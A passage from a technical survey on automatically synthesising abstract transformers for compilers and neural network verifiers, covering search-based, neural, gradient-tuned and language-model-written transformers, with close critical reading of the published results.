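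In principle, Amurth could write a neural network verifier's bound generator functions, using a language with l, u, arithmetic and if-then-else. For sigmoid or GELU, the solver would have to reason about exponentials over the real numbers, which often can't be done exactly. Amurth's definition of precision is also a problem, because it counts one transformer as more precise than another only if its output lies inside the other's for every input. For a ReLU whose interval contains zero, the lower line αx is tighter for positive x when α is large and tighter for negative x when α is small. Every α from 0 to 1 is therefore a best choice in Amurth's sense, and its guarantee doesn't help pick the slope. *Fast and Complete* and the slope-tuning methods that followed it mostly address that choice.

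*Synthesizing Abstract Transformers for Reduced-Product Domains* (2024) applies the same two checks to combinations of domains.

### Intersecting many small transformers

In *Nice to Meet You*, Peng, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) aimed to synthesise many transformers without templates. They worked on LLVM, a compiler framework that uses transformers to decide which optimisations are safe. LLVM's developers have refined its transformers by hand for more than 20 years, yet only 30 of the 1,713 operations specific to x86-64 processors have one. When an operation has no transformer, the compiler must assume the result could be any value.

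Their tool, NiceToMeetYou, relies on the fact that the intersection of sound outputs is also sound. For the maximum of two integers in the intervals [a, b] and [c, d], these three outputs are all sound, where M is the largest integer the machine can store:

- [0, max(b, d)]
- [a, M]
- [c, M]

For the inputs [2, 5] and [3, 4], the three programs give [0, 5], [2, M] and [3, M]. None of these is exact, but their intersection, [3, 5], is. So the search only needs to find short programs, each covering cases that the earlier ones handle badly.

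Each search starts from about 30 random instructions and changes one at a time, replacing either the operation or one of its arguments. It keeps changes that lower the program's score, and sometimes keeps one that raises it. The score combines the share of test inputs on which the program is unsound with a measure of how little the program adds to the transformers already found. The tests are exhaustive for integers of up to four bits and use random samples for longer ones. After 1,000 steps, the solver Z3 checks the best candidates for every length from 1 to 64 bits, and the tool discards any candidate that Z3 can't prove sound in time. The tool runs 100 searches in parallel, and synthesizing transformers for each operation took about six hours on a 40-core server.

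Some searches take a precise but unsound program and look for a condition under which it is sound. For example, a program that returns L unchanged as the remainder of L divided by R is unsound in general, but it is sound if the largest possible L is smaller than the smallest possible R. One such search found this condition, which LLVM's own transformer for remainders lacked.

Peng and colleagues tested 40 operations in two domains. One domain tracks which bits of an integer are certainly 0 or certainly 1, and the other uses intervals. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 random 8-bit inputs on which each transformer returned the best possible output.

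| Operation | Domain | Synthesised | LLVM | Intersection of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsigned remainder | Known bits | 59.0 | 52.7 | 70.6 |
| Exact unsigned division | Known bits | 15.3 | 33.9 | 42.2 |
| Addition | Known bits | 58.7 | 100 | 100 |
| Left shift with no overflow | Intervals | 88.3 | 49.8 | 100 |
| Signed division | Intervals | 12.3 | 100 | 100 |

The paper concludes that 26 synthesised transformers are either more precise than LLVM's or improve them by intersection. Judging by its full results, 14 improve an LLVM transformer when intersected with it, and the other 12 are for operations that LLVM doesn't cover. One of the 12, exact signed division on intervals, was no more precise in the 8-bit test than assuming nothing about the result. Only four synthesised transformers are more precise than LLVM's on their own, one of them by a single test input.

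The gains are smaller still on real programs. When Peng and colleagues replaced LLVM's known-bits transformers with their own and compiled nine benchmark programs, compilation took 0.1% to 10% longer and the compiler lost 0% to 23% of its known bits. Intersecting the results of both sets of transformers while compiling the video library FFmpeg added 14 known bits to 3.7 million. So the method is mainly useful for operations that have no existing transformer.

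It also helps with compound operations. For the absolute value, combining synthesised transformers for the elementary steps gave the best output on 4% of inputs, while a transformer synthesised for the whole operation did so on all inputs. Decomposition loses precision here for the same reason as for Swish.

### The choice of language and search moves

Peng and colleagues gave Amurth the same 29 basic operations that their own tool, NiceToMeetYou, uses, and Amurth either timed out or returned "anything is possible". With its templates and helper functions, Amurth had found the best transformer for each of nine integer operations on signed and unsigned intervals, while NiceToMeetYou found the best one for only three. Peng and colleagues point out that those hints come quite close to the solution and differ from one operation to the next.

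Their own tool also involves such choices. Every candidate starts by splitting the inputs into integers and ends by building the output from integers, so the search covers only the part in between. The set of basic operations also matters. Peng and colleagues repeated the known-bits experiment with two smaller sets. The full set gave the most precise result for 16 operations, a set without multiplication and division for 14, and a set with only addition, subtraction and bitwise operations for 5. The other five were ties. A smaller set can give better results because the search spends less time on irrelevant operations, but the best choice differs between problems.

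The choice of search moves also affects the results. Searching for conditions improved precision on 19 of the 40 known-bits operations. For addition on intervals, the tool found the best transformer in two rounds with this move and failed to find it in five rounds without the move. *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025) avoids tuning a search in another way, by having language models write the candidates.

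Intersecting the synthesised approximations would suit a verifier that tracks intervals or general polyhedra. On [−2, 2], for example, the lower lines 0 and x for ReLU are both sound, and using both reduces the enclosed area from 4 to 2. But DeepPoly allows only one lower line per neuron, and the intersection of two zonotopes is usually not a zonotope. A verifier with such a restriction could instead take a weighted average of the synthesised lines and tune the weights, as PROVER does with its five planes.

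The search would also need changes to handle linear bounds over real numbers. It relies on finite domains, where the tests can cover every short integer, and on each set of values having a single tightest shape. Neither is true for these bounds. Peng and colleagues conjecture that their method would extend to domains that relate several variables, but they haven't tried it.

### Networks trained as transformers

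The transformer can be a neural network instead of a program, taking the input shape and outputting another shape. *Neural Abstract Interpretation* (Gomber and Singh, 2025) trains such networks with a loss that has two weighted parts, one for unsoundness and one for looseness.

If a hand-written transformer exists, it supplies the correct answers. When the correct answer is [0, 5] and the network returns [0, 4], the soundness loss is 1. If no hand-written transformer exists, a solver finds the actual output that lies farthest outside the network's answer. For the absolute value on [−10, 15], a network that returns [0, 12] misses 15, so the loss is 3.

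The two parts of the loss pull in opposite directions, and the weights determine the balance. These are the results for the absolute value on intervals, with hand-written answers and 10,000 test inputs:

| Weight on soundness (weight on looseness is 1) | Sound outputs | Average excess width of the sound outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.39% | 1.57 |
| 5 | 66.88% | 11.70 |
| 10 | 97.72% | 18.41 |
| 50 | 99.99% | 40.63 |

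Octagons, which bound the sums and differences of pairs of variables, are harder. The best network for merging two octagons was sound on 79.2% of 1,000 test inputs, and the best one for assignments was sound on 77.3%.

A transformer that is sound 99.99% of the time is still not reliable enough for verification. An MNIST network of the size Paulsen and Wang used has 2,608 neurons that need bounds. If the transformer failed independently on one neuron in 10,000, each proof would have a 23% chance of containing at least one unsound bound. Even a perfect test score doesn't prove soundness, because there are infinitely many possible inputs. Gomber and Singh suggest checking each output and using a hand-written transformer whenever the check fails, but an expert would have to write that transformer. In a later paper with Banerjee, they state that the lack of guarantees makes such networks unsuitable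 for program analysis.

Dvijotham and colleagues' learned verifier avoids this problem because its network only predicts dual variables, and every value of those gives a sound bound.

### A family of sound outputs, searched by gradients

Gomber, Banerjee and Singh (2026) extend that safer approach to general program analysis in *Evolving Abstract Transformers for Gradient-Guided, Adaptable Abstract Interpretation*, originally titled *Universal Synthesis of Differentiably Tunable Numerical Abstract Transformers*. Their method constructs a family of sound outputs and uses gradients to choose among them.

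It works for any domain whose shapes are sets of linear inequalities, such as intervals, octagons and polyhedra, and for any operation that sets variables to polynomials of degree at most two in the variables' old values. The operation may be conditional, as long as the condition is a set of linear inequalities.

One of the paper's examples is the assignment x := x − y, when the analyser already knows that

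x ≤ 10, 1 ≤ y ≤ 11, x − y ≤ −1 and x + y ≤ 21.

Suppose we need a lower bound on −x after the assignment, which means a lower bound on y − x before it. The third inequality gives the exact answer, 1. ELINA, a widely used library of hand-written transformers, uses only the separate ranges of x and y to save time, and gets 1 − 10 = −9.

The new method adds each inequality that links the variables to the objective, with a weight λ that can't be negative:

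y − x + λ₁(x − y + 1) + λ₂(x + y − 21).

For every permitted x and y, the brackets are zero or negative, so this expression is at most y − x. Its minimum over the separate ranges of x and y is therefore a sound lower bound for any weights, and a simple formula gives that minimum. Since x has no lower limit here, the minimum is finite only if λ₁ + λ₂ ≤ 1, so the method adds this constraint on the weights. With λ₂ = 0, the bound is 10λ₁ − 9.

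Gradient ascent starts from λ₁ = 0, which gives ELINA's bound of −9. In the paper's run, λ₁ moves to 0.3, 0.6 and 1, and the bound rises to −6, −3 and 1. If a step breaks a constraint on the weights, the next steps reduce the violation. The method returns the best valid bound it has found, so the result is never worse than the starting bound. Dvijotham and colleagues' dual variables use the same principle.

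When the new values are linear in the old ones, some choice of weights gives the most precise bound. For quadratic operations, the method splits the objective into terms with one or two variables and minimises each separately. The sum of the separate minima can't exceed the true minimum, so the bound stays sound, but there may be no choice of weights that gives the most precise bound.

Gomber and colleagues also merge consecutive assignments into a single operation. Suppose x starts at 30 and y at 10, and a loop repeatedly sets x to x + y and then doubles y. x − y is 20 after every iteration, but an analyser that handles the two assignments separately can't prove it.

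They tested their tool, AbsEvolve, on 57 programs, comparing the facts it proved at 237 program points with ELINA's. With linear operations only, it needed five gradient steps per transformer to match the most precise results everywhere:

| Domain | AbsEvolve, five steps | Linear programs solved with Gurobi | Points with stronger facts than ELINA's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zones (ranges of variables and of their differences) | 72 s | 230 s | 121 |
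| Octagons | 111 s | 350 s | 59 |

ELINA took about 20 seconds on each domain. Including quadratic operations raised the last column to 135 and 113. With polyhedra, AbsEvolve proved stronger facts than ELINA at 45 of 195 points. Random weights gave no improvement over the starting point, so the gradients are essential.

### Applying the family to a neural network

The supported class includes multiplication, so the method could provide tunable bounds for the products in LSTMs and attention layers. Swish also illustrates the possible benefit, since it decomposes into a product y·z, where z is the sigmoid of y. Suppose y is in [−1.5, 5.5], so z is in [0.18, 0.996]. If the verifier ignores the dependence of z on y, the highest constant lower bound on the product is −1.5 × 0.996 = −1.494. Adding the sigmoid's upper line, z ≤ 0.22y + 0.51, with a weight of about 1.05 raises this bound to −0.63.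 The true minimum of Swish is about −0.28.

A verifier could get the same −0.63 without the new method by tuning the weighted average of the product rule's two lower planes, as Shi and colleagues do. So for products, the new method's advantage is that nobody has to derive the planes by hand.

The user first has to choose which combinations of variables the method should bound. For polyhedra, it uses the zone directions by default, which are single variables and differences between two variables. For a ReLU with input x in [−2, 2] and output z, these directions give 0 ≤ z ≤ 2 and 0 ≤ z − x ≤ 2. These bounds include both standard lower lines, z ≥ 0 and z ≥ x, but not the upper line z ≤ 0.5x + 1, because its slope is neither 0 nor 1. To get that line, a verifier would have to supply the direction z − 0.5x, and in general a different direction for each neuron. It could also tune the slope by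 gradient descent, as SLiR does.

The class of operations is a tighter restriction. The method can handle ReLU by treating its two linear pieces separately and combining the results, an extension that Gomber and colleagues describe. Sigmoid, tanh and GELU are not polynomials, so a verifier would still need another method or an expert to bound them first.

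## Large language models as authors of transformers

A language model can write a whole transformer, including its case analysis, and a separate program can check it. *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* presented such a system in November 2025. Gu, Singh and Singh published a revised version, *SAIL*, in June 2026.

### ConstraintFlow and ProveSound

The language models write in ConstraintFlow, a small programming language for describing verifiers. Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2024), in *ConstraintFlow*, designed it so that a domain and its transformers take tens of lines of code, where existing libraries need thousands. For DeepPoly, the user declares each neuron's four bounds (l, u and the two lines). A transformer lists the possible cases for the input interval and gives four new bounds for each. For the absolute value |x|, it amounts to this:

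| Input interval | New l | New u | Lower line | Upper line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l ≥ 0 | l | u | x | x |
| u ≤ 0 | −u | −l | −x | −x |
| l < 0 < u | 0 | max(u, −l) | x | chord between the endpoints |

ProveSound takes such a program and either proves it sound or returns a counterexample, which is an input interval and a value of x for which one of the bounds fails. One proof covers every input interval. According to Singh and colleagues, it also covers networks with any number of layers and millions of weights per layer. Paulsen and Wang's offline generators come with a proof only for intervals between −10 and 10.

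### One round of the search

Each round has four steps:

1. The prompt gives a language model the grammar of ConstraintFlow, a description of the domain, some helper functions and two finished transformers, one for |x| and one for affine layers. The model returns several candidates for the requested operation.
2. A parser looks for mistakes such as unmatched brackets, undefined names or "&&" in place of "and". A second model receives the error message and repairs the code. After too many failed repairs, the system discards the candidate.
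3. ProveSound checks each remaining candidate. If one is sound, the search ends and returns it.
4. Otherwise, the system computes a cost for each unsound candidate. The one with the lowest cost so far goes into the next prompt, together with its counterexamples.

Unlike Amurth, this loop has no precision check.

The helper functions contain part of some answers. One computes the slope of a chord of x(x + 3)/6, the curved piece of the test function HardSwish. Amurth needed similar hints for its harder operations.

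### HardSigmoid on [−4, 4]

HardSigmoid approximates the sigmoid with three straight pieces. It equals 0 for x ≤ −3, (x + 3)/6 between −3 and 3, and 1 for x ≥ 3. The hardest case is an interval that contains both corners, such as [−4, 4]. Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, generated the chord between the endpoints as both the lower and the upper line. On [−4, 4], the chord is x/8 + 1/2.

| x | HardSigmoid | Failed line, x/8 + 1/2 | Sound lower line, (x + 3)/7 | Sound upper line, (x + 4)/7 |
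|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0 | 0 | −0.143 | 0 |
| −3 | 0 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.143 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.429 | 0.571 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.857 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.143 |

The chord is not a sound bound on either side, because it lies 0.125 above the function at −3 and 0.125 below it at 3. A sound upper line must lie on or above both the left endpoint and the corner at (3, 1), and the line through those two points is sound. The sound lower line passes through the other corner and the right endpoint. No sound pair of lines encloses a smaller area. The two lines are parallel here, so DeepZ can also use them, as the band x/7 + 1/2 + ε/14.

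For any interval with l < −3 and u > 3, the upper line is (x − l)/(3 − l) and the lower line is (x + 3)/(u + 3). To prove the upper line sound between the corners, the checker must show that

(x − l)/(3 − l) ≥ (x + 3)/6.

Multiplying both sides by 6(3 − l), which is positive, and subtracting gives

6(x − l) − (x + 3)(3 − l) = (3 − x)(−l − 3).

Both factors on the right are positive, so the line is sound for every such interval. ProveSound passes questions like this to the solver Z3, which can decide them because they involve only polynomials.

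The paper uses HardSigmoid because it had no hand-written DeepPoly transformer for a model to recall. But HardSigmoid is a rescaled hard tanh, with hardtanh(x) = 2·HardSigmoid(3x) − 1, and ConstraintFlow already had a hand-written transformer for hard tanh. A model that could recall that transformer would only have needed to change its constants.

### Measuring unsoundness

A verdict of "unsound" doesn't tell the model whether it is getting closer, so Gu and colleagues also measure how badly a candidate fails. For each counterexample interval, the system samples values of x and measures how far f(x) lies outside the candidate's bounds. It multiplies each error by a weight,

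w(x) = φ(x) / (sum of φ over all samples), where φ(x) = ln(1 + e^|f′(x)|),

and the cost is the largest weighted error over all samples and intervals. The weight is higher where the function is steep, because Gu and colleagues expect more mistakes there.

The paper's example samples the nine integers in [−4, 4]. Samples on the sloping piece, including its ends, each have a weight of 0.114, and those on the flat pieces each have 0.101, so steepness has little effect on the weights. The failed line's cost is 0.114 × 0.125 = 0.014. The first three rows below are the paper's examples, and the last applies the same calculation to a much wider interval.

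| Interval | Failed line | Largest error | Number of samples | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−4, 4] | (x + 4)/8 | 0.125 | 9 | 0.014 |
| [−5, 4] | (x + 5)/9 | 0.222 | 10 | 0.023 |
| [−5, 5] | (x + 5)/10 | 0.2 | 11 | 0.019 |
| [−50, 50] | (x + 50)/100 | 0.47 | 101 | 0.005 |

On [−50, 50], the line is off by almost half of the function's range but has the lowest cost. The weights always add up to 1, so each extra sample makes all of them smaller. If the samples stay one unit apart, the cost understates errors on wide intervals. The cost also depends on which counterexamples Z3 happens to return. These flaws can misdirect the search, but they can't make an unsound transformer pass, because ProveSound does the final check.

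### The convergence theorem

The system replaces its best candidate only if a new one lowers the cost by more than a fixed amount λ, set to 0.0001. Gu and colleagues prove that a search starting from cost C reaches cost zero after at most C/λ successful steps, rounded up. They describe this as a guarantee that the search converges to a sound transformer.

The theorem counts only successful steps, and a language model is not guaranteed to produce one. In Llama 4's run on HardSigmoid, ProveSound rejected 16 candidates, and apparently only five of them set a new lowest cost. The run began at a cost of 2.524, so the theorem allows more than 25,000 successful steps, whereas the longest runs in the experiments lasted 80 rounds.

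The 2025 version returned the best unsound candidate, marked as a failure, when the attempts ran out. The revised version returns a trivially sound transformer instead, such as the constant bounds 0 and 1 for HardSigmoid. Gu and colleagues report that no run has needed this fallback.

### Results by model and operation

The experiments used GPT-5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Claude Opus 4 from Anthropic, and Llama 4 Maverick. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and much stronger ones have come out since. GPT-5 wrote a sound transformer for HardSigmoid in the DeepPoly domain in its first round. GPT-4o also needed one round, during which ProveSound returned three counterexamples before accepting a candidate.

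The table gives the number of rounds for each operation, with the number of counterexamples in brackets. ReLU6 is min(6, max(0, x)).

| Operation | GPT-5 | Llama 4 Maverick | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 (0) | 1 (0) | 1 (0) |
| ReLU6 | 1 (0) | 1 (0) | 15 (1) |
| HardSigmoid | 1 (0) | 28 (16) | 40 (9) |
| Hard tanh | 1 (1) | 75 (15) | 45 (7) |
| HardSwish | 4 (0) | 40 (10) | 80 (14) |
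| Affine layer | 10 (0) | 15 (0) | 15 (0) |

GPT-5 was clearly the best of the three. The results for the other two are harder to interpret, because the paper reports only the best of several runs per task. ReLU6, HardSigmoid and hard tanh are the same function up to shifting and scaling, yet Llama 4 took 1, 28 and 75 rounds on them.

Some of these runs may have failed. All three models spent exactly 10 or 15 rounds on affine layers without a counterexample, although the prompt contains a finished transformer for these layers. They seem to have reached a limit on the number of rounds. Claude's 80 rounds on HardSwish match the limit in another experiment in the paper.

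### Does the cost help?

The paper tested Llama 4 on 14 operations with parts of the system switched off. Without the cost, ten of the 14 runs went on for 80 rounds, apparently the limit, and the same ten did so when the repair step was also removed. The repair step made far more of the code valid, but the model didn't finish any more operations with it.

The paper concludes that the cost is essential, but its counts support this for only five of the ten operations: HardSigmoid, hard tanh, HardSwish, and the maximum and product of two neurons. With the full system, the model solved ReLU6 and the minimum of two neurons in the first round and got no counterexamples, so the system never computed a cost. The cost therefore can't explain why the same tasks took 80 rounds without it. The other three operations, affine layers and two kinds of pooling, took 15 rounds with no counterexamples, so the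 system computed no cost for them either.

Even for those five, the comparison may not isolate the effect of the cost. The paper says that without the cost the model relied only on repair messages, which suggests that the prompt also left out the counterexamples. Counterexamples without the numerical score might have worked just as well.

### Sound but loose

The cost is zero for every sound transformer, however loose, and the search stops at the first one it finds. Two HardSigmoid programs in the paper's appendix illustrate the problem.

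The first program is unsound. It has exactly the tight lines derived above for intervals that contain both corners, but its upper line is wrong for intervals that contain only the left corner. That line should be the chord, but the program multiplies the chord's slope by l. For the interval [−4, 2], ProveSound returned the counterexample x = 1.5, where HardSigmoid is 0.75 and the correct chord is 0.76, but the program's upper line is −0.28. Deleting the factor l would fix the error.

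The second program is sound, but for intervals that contain both corners it returns the flat lines 0 and 1. On [−4, 4], these lines enclose an area of 8, seven times the area between the tight lines. The revised system also uses the flat lines when its search fails. A run that produced the second program would accept it and stop.

Gu and colleagues argue that the search produces tight bounds indirectly. The examples in the prompt steer the model away from trivial bounds, and many early candidates are tight but unsound, so correcting them tends to give bounds that are both tight and sound. They add that the runs on HardSigmoid reach the tight lines. The argument doesn't apply to candidates that start out loose and sound, because the search stops as soon as it finds one.

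One example is GPT-5's sigmoid transformer, which took one round and no counterexamples. For l < 0 < u, it returns the flat lines 0 and 1. The next table compares some of GPT-5's lines with the tightest ones.

| Function and interval | Lower line | Upper line | Area enclosed | Smallest possible area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid on [−2, 2] | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0.22 |
| Sigmoid on [2, 4] | 0.5 | 0.25x + 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.04 |
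| GELU on [2, 3] | 0.5x | x | 1.25 | 0.01 |
| ELU on [−2, −1] | −1 | chord | 0.25 | 0.03 |

CROWN's hand-written sigmoid rule, from 2018, is far tighter. An easy improvement would be to continue the search after the first sound candidate and keep the sound candidate with the smallest area.

### GELU, ELU and sigmoid

These three functions are the hardest for experts, and they involve exponentials or the error function, which Z3 can't handle. The paper's team therefore checked the candidates and supplied the counterexamples by hand. GPT-5 needed ten rounds and nine counterexamples for GELU, and seven rounds and four counterexamples for ELU. dReal accepts such functions, although it can raise false alarms when a line touches the curve, as these lines do.

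The paper states that no earlier transformer for GELU or ELU was sound for every interval. The claim about GELU is doubtful, because the verifier that Shi and colleagues described in 2024 already had a hand-written rule for GELU.

The lines for GELU are simple:

- If the interval is negative, the lower line is 0.5x and the upper line is 0.
- If it is positive, the lower line is 0.5x and the upper line is x.
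- If it contains zero, the lower line is 0.5x and the upper line is the chord.

All of them are sound. GELU(x) is x·Φ(x), where Φ(x) lies between 0 and ½ for negative x and between ½ and 1 for positive x. GELU(x) therefore lies between 0.5x and 0 for negative x and between 0.5x and x for positive x. For intervals that contain zero, the chord lies above the curve, as in Shi and colleagues' rule.

GELU falls to about −0.17 near x = −0.75 before it rises, but a caption in *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* says that it is monotonic, so that the numeric output bounds l and u come directly from the endpoints of the input interval. On [−3, 0], the endpoints give the range [−0.004, 0], which leaves out most of the values that GELU takes. On [−3, −1], they give a lower bound of −0.004 and an upper bound of −0.159, so the range is empty.

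A transformer with these bounds is unsound, even though its lines are correct. Full back-substitution uses the lines and might never use the faulty numbers, but a verifier that stops early, or that feeds the GELU output straight into a product, would use them. The appendix prints code only for HardSigmoid, so the mistake may be only in the caption and not in GPT-5's program for GELU. ProveSound would have caught an error in the program if Z3 could handle GELU.

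The ELU transformer closely follows the example for |x| in the prompt. When the interval contains zero, both use the line x as the lower bound and the chord as the upper bound. The lower bound is sound for ELU because e^x − 1 is never less than x, but on [−4, 0.5] it drops to −4, while ELU never goes below −1. For negative intervals, the transformer switches to the flat line −1. On [−0.2, −0.1], that line is about 0.86 below the curve, while the line x would be only about 0.01 below it.

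### Certified fractions

The paper's experiments used GPT-5's transformers to verify image classifiers in the DeepPoly domain. Each MNIST pixel could vary by 0.005, about a sixth of the change in Paulsen and Wang's tests. On CIFAR, only one pixel could vary, by 0.8. In the table, a dash means that ConstraintFlow had no hand-written transformer for comparison.

| Network | Activation | GPT-5's transformer: certified fraction | Hand-written: certified fraction |
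|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional, six layers | ReLU | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MNIST, convolutional, three layers | ReLU6 | 1.00 | – |
| MNIST, 5×100 | Hard tanh | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| MNIST, 6×500 | HardSigmoid | 1.00 | – |
| MNIST, 3×100 | GELU | 0.94 | – |
| MNIST, 4×1024 | GELU | 1.00 | – |
| MNIST, 3×100 | ELU | 0.14 | – |
| CIFAR, convolutional, three layers | ReLU | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR, 4×100 | ReLU6 | 0.45 | – |
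| CIFAR, 7×1024 | Hard tanh | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| CIFAR, 4×100 | HardSwish | 0.12 | – |
| CIFAR, 6×500 | HardSigmoid | 1.00 | – |
| CIFAR, 6×500 | GELU | 1.00 | – |
| CIFAR, 7×1024 | GELU | 0.98 | – |

The full results include 30 networks with ReLU or hard tanh for which a hand-written transformer exists, and GPT-5's transformers give the same results as the hand-written ones on all of them. According to the paper, GPT-5's programs are written differently but compute the same bounds. The ReLU rule was probably in GPT-5's training data, because DeepPoly's paper and code have been public since 2019.

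The other rows are less reliable. The appendix gives 0.29 instead of 1.00 for what appears to be the same MNIST HardSigmoid network. Other HardSigmoid results are also odd. The verifier certifies about 21% to 23% of images for MNIST networks with three layers but 100% for those with nine, even though bounds usually get looser with depth. A network that had failed to train and gave every image the same label would score 100%, because the fraction counts only correctly classified images. The paper doesn't report how accurate the networks are.

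The GELU results don't fit the published lines. If a network computes GELU(a) − GELU(b) with a fixed at 2 and b fixed at 1, the true output is 1.11. The lines only show that GELU(2) is at least 1 and GELU(1) is at most 1, so the verifier can prove only that the difference is at least 0. This looseness doesn't shrink with the pixel change, and it should accumulate across layers. DeepPoly's ReLU bounds, by contrast, are exact for every neuron whose input can't change sign. Yet on MNIST the paper reports 0.98 for a GELU network with nine layers of 200 neurons and 0.86 for a ReLU network of the same size. The tests may have used a different GELU transformer from the one in the figure, or the faulty numeric bounds may have affected the results.

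The 0.14 for ELU is easier to explain, since the flat lower line −1 is loose for most negative inputs. The network itself could also be less robust, but no result from a hand-written transformer is available to check this.

The samples also seem small. The paper reports using the full test set in batches of 100, but the MNIST fractions look like they were computed from 100 images or slightly fewer. For example, 0.8557 is 83 out of 97.

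The DeepZ results were similar. GPT-5's transformers matched the hand-written ones on all eight ReLU networks, including a CIFAR network on which both certified only 1.4% of images. For HardSigmoid, which had no hand-written DeepZ rule, GPT-5's transformers certified between 15% and 24% of images on four MNIST networks. GPT-5 again needed one round for HardSigmoid, while Claude Opus 4 needed 32.

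### Proofs that a language model writes too

Gu and colleagues suggest that Lean or Rocq, proof assistants that check every step of a formal proof, could replace ProveSound. A language model could then write both the transformer and its proof, and no one would have to trust either. The argument above for GELU's lines takes only a few steps. The proof assistant would reject any attempted proof that GELU is monotonic, because the claim is false.

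No published system seems to use language models to write machine-checked proofs for verifier bounds yet, but they already write such proofs in the neighbouring field of compiler verification. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (2026) presents Trivet, which proves that code rewritten by the LLVM compiler behaves like the original. It splits each proof into cases, proves the routine ones itself and leaves precisely stated gaps for the language model to fill. A transformer also divides naturally into cases according to where l and u lie, which would leave the model one inequality to prove for each line.

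*Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) suggests which tasks are easy for such models. The model first tried to finish an abandoned proof of about 1,200 lines and got stuck repeating the same attempts. It did much better when it started over with instructions to follow the structure of an existing proof for a similar part of the compiler. It often worked for hours without supervision and completed whole cases, but it struggled with the part the researchers considered simplest. Related activation functions also have similar bounds, so a finished proof for the sigmoid could serve as a template for tanh.

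Some of the groundwork exists in Lean. *TorchLean: Formalizing Neural Networks in Lean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) defines neural networks so that the network a user runs and the one a proof describes have the same meaning. It lists tools for checking certificates, for proving that a classifier keeps its prediction across an input region, and for proving limits on rounding errors. Such proofs could catch mistakes such as rounding a line's coefficients incorrectly, or bounding one formula for GELU and running another. They would not show that the bounds are tight, so a language model could pass the checker with the flat lines 0 and 1.
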